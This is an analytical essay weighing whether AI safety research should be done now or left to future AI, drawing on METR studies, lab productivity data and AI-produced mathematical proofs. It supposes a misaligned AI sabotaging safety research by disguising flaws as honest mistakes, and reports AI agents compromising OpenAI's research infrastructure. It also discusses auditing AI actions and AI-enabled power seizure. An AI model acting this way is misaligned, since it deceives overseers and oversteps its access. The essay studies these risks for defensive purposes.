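The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Human times for long tasks are expensive to collect. In the task set it used in January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

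Work inside a company is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated the length of real work tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The agents can still be useful, because a researcher can run several at once and throw away the failures, provided she can recognise them.

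### Where judgment is still weak

Safety research questions often have no known answer to check against, so the models' results on open-ended tasks matter more here than their average results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is a large part of what safety researchers do. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

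AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a tougher test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them because of results from poor or made-up data. They also gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach.

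The evidence from Anthropic points towards faster change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

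Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much." Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

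AI already does a lot of research work, but people still choose most of the questions. Infobae reported that when OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers named ideas behind the company's two latest major models, they credited people with all of them. For the newer model, some researchers in another group said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent.

### The case for leaving it to AI

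Hanson wanted to leave safety work to future people who would know more. In the newer version of his argument, the work is left to AI, which may soon supply far more labour than today's safety researchers can. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

Suppose people do 3,000 researcher-years of safety work between now and AGI, and AI adds the equivalent of another 100,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total, as Cotton-Barratt suggested, AI's contribution reduces the value of an extra year of research today by about 97%. Someone who believed these figures might do better to earn money now and buy AI labour with it later.

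Money may not buy that much, though. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on making a small language model train faster. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and paying people became cheaper once spending passed a threshold of at most roughly $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*. Both models now have stronger successors, but the result is still a reason not to count a million hours of agent time as a million hours of research.

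In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful case for using AI labour. He described two feedback loops, one in which AI helps people build more capable AI and another in which it helps them make AI safe. The second has to keep up with the first. He hoped for a "sweet spot" in which AI can improve safety enormously but can't yet overpower people who are taking precautions. Developers may need to slow down to stay in it long enough.

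This means human researchers need to get the world safely to the point where AI can do most of the work, rather than solve everything themselves.

### Somebody has to check it

A misaligned AI could undermine safety research by doing the work slightly badly and making the flaws look like honest mistakes. Even an aligned AI makes mistakes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* reported that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can require a lot of correction.

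Suppose checking a piece of AI research takes a person a tenth as long as doing it. A thousand people checking full-time for three years could then check 30,000 researcher-years of work. If AI produced 100,000 researcher-years, people would have to leave the other 70,000 unread or take them on trust. A method that halved the checking time would let them check another 30,000, so early research on checking becomes more valuable as AI produces more.

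People will have to use AI to check AI. But they will need a reason to trust the checker, and at some point that reason has to come from something people have established for themselves.

Shlegeris's 2023 essay has a good example of a problem that somebody could work on in advance, which is how to choose the actions to review when people can review only 0.1% of what AI systems do. If an AI takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, reviewers who pick 1,000 at random have about a 10% chance of catching even one of the harmful ones. With a selection method 100 times better, they would catch about ten. Shlegeris imagined spending four years on a problem like this and then being exactly the person a company wanted to hire.

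### Some things take time however many researchers there are

People at Anthropic who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The polls were informal and people may well have exaggerated, but both figures could be right. If half the work of building a better model goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace.

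METR saw no sign of a bottleneck large enough to stop further progress, so the slow half may be shrinking. But some safety research is slow too, such as testing whether a model stays honest through a year of use, or measuring how people's judgment changes after two years of relying on AI advice. If those results matter for the first automated research labs, researchers have to start the studies before the labs exist.

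Rodriguez pointed out that faster research also leaves people less time to make sure each new model is safe before it helps build the next one. If thorough testing takes three months and a company replaces its main research model every two months, the company will always rely on a model that nobody has finished testing.

### Early choices shape the researchers

AI systems that do research will inherit the goals, training methods and security arrangements that people are choosing now. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and brought the systems back with tighter restrictions. If the company had planned to leave its safety research to those agents, it would have had to fix them first.

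AI labour won't automatically go to safety either. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most powerful class of models because of their possible hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI studied, the computing power going to that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving to other models. A company that wants half of its AI labour to go to safety will have to decide that beforehand and stick to it when a competitor catches up. OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

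The documented weeks that people at OpenAI worked on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. This would be odd if AI were about to make such work pointless, though the company also had immediate problems to fix.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that people can leave many problems to later AI systems, but not those where the chance to act will pass before such systems exist. For example, a small group could use AI to seize power before anyone had built an AI wise enough to advise on how to prevent it.

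### Near in years, far in ideas

Automated research is also the clearest example of Barnett's 2020 worry that, with rapid growth, AGI could arrive soon even if building it still takes many new ideas.

For example, suppose AGI is three years away, and research moves at twice its old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. The field will change as much in those three years as it would have in 14 years at the old pace. If safety results become irrelevant at a rate of 10% per year at the old pace, a result has a 74% chance of still being relevant after three ordinary years, but only a 25% chance after these three.

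This makes short AGI forecasts somewhat less reassuring. Hanson's complaint about planning for distant technology seems weaker when AGI is three years away, but it could still apply if the ideas are 14 years away. More than half of the change in this example also comes in the last year, when researchers have the least time to respond.

How serious this is depends on what the extra research changes. Benchmark scores can improve twice as fast because people are refining the same basic methods much faster, and a test for deception might still work after those refinements. The test would be more likely to fail if AI discovered a new way to build AI systems. The Anthropic figures don't show which kind of change is happening.

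### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is the field where AI has surpassed human researchers by the most, so it gives some idea of what happens to the researchers' earlier work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

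A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that the proof relied on earlier human work that OpenAI hadn't properly credited. So at least some of the earlier research was still valuable, because it contributed to the AI's solution.

This is only limited reassurance, because we don't know whether the AI could have found the proof without the earlier work, or how much longer it would have taken. We also notice the earlier results that the proof used and overlook the decades of attempts that contributed nothing. A mathematician who spent the last ten years on one of those attempts would probably have done better to wait.

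Mathematicians can wait because the problem stays the same and nothing terrible happens while it's open. Unlike a theorem from 1975, which is still true in 2026, a hypothetical safety experiment from that year would be about a machine that nobody uses now.

Proofs are also unusually easy to trust. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line, the first version would take a person about 24 years of full-time work to read, and the second about five weeks. But nobody has to read either to know that the conclusion follows, because both are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If AI produced 17 million lines of argument that a new system was safe,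 there would be no program to check them.

Early work that defined a problem exactly did especially well. Before an AI could prove that Yang–Mills theory exists, somebody had to define what that would mean, which the physicists Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten had done for the prize in 2000. Nobody has defined as exactly what it would take for an AGI to be safe. That may be impossible, but even good definitions of parts of the problem would give AIs doing research something to work on and give people a way to tell whether the AIs had succeeded.

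### What to leave and what to do now

A safety task is good to leave for AI if people can easily check the answer, the work takes little calendar time, and nothing important depends on it in the meantime. Some current tasks are fairly easy to sort by these criteria.

| Task | When to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routine experiments with a clear score | Mostly later | Agents are already good at these, and will get cheaper |
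| Proofs of exactly stated conjectures | Mostly later | A computer can check them |
| Artificial examples of future failures | Now, but less as AGI gets closer | Researchers will be able to study real failures in real models |
| Ways to check AI research and catch sabotage | Now | People need them before they can use the rest of the labour |
| Security and monitoring for research agents | Now | The agents are already at work |
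| Studies of behaviour over months or years | Start now | More researchers can't make the months pass faster |
| Rules on when to stop and how much AI labour goes to safety | Now | Companies will find them harder to agree on in the middle of a race |

The third row comes from Shlegeris's own work. In 2023 he spent much of his time building situations that he thought resembled later dangers. He expected this work to become partly obsolete once researchers could find alarming behaviour in the models they already had. Someone starting a two-year project of that kind today has reason to ask whether a model will show the same behaviour unprompted before the project ends.

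Research into new safety techniques is the hardest to classify. Shlegeris thought it might be too late for this research in the endgame, and that nobody should count on AI to do it for them. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make his second point less certain, because they show that AI can do original work when the criteria for success are clear. It has much less of a record when nobody knows what those criteria are. A researcher with an idea for a new technique has good reason to work on it now, if only to figure out how to test it.
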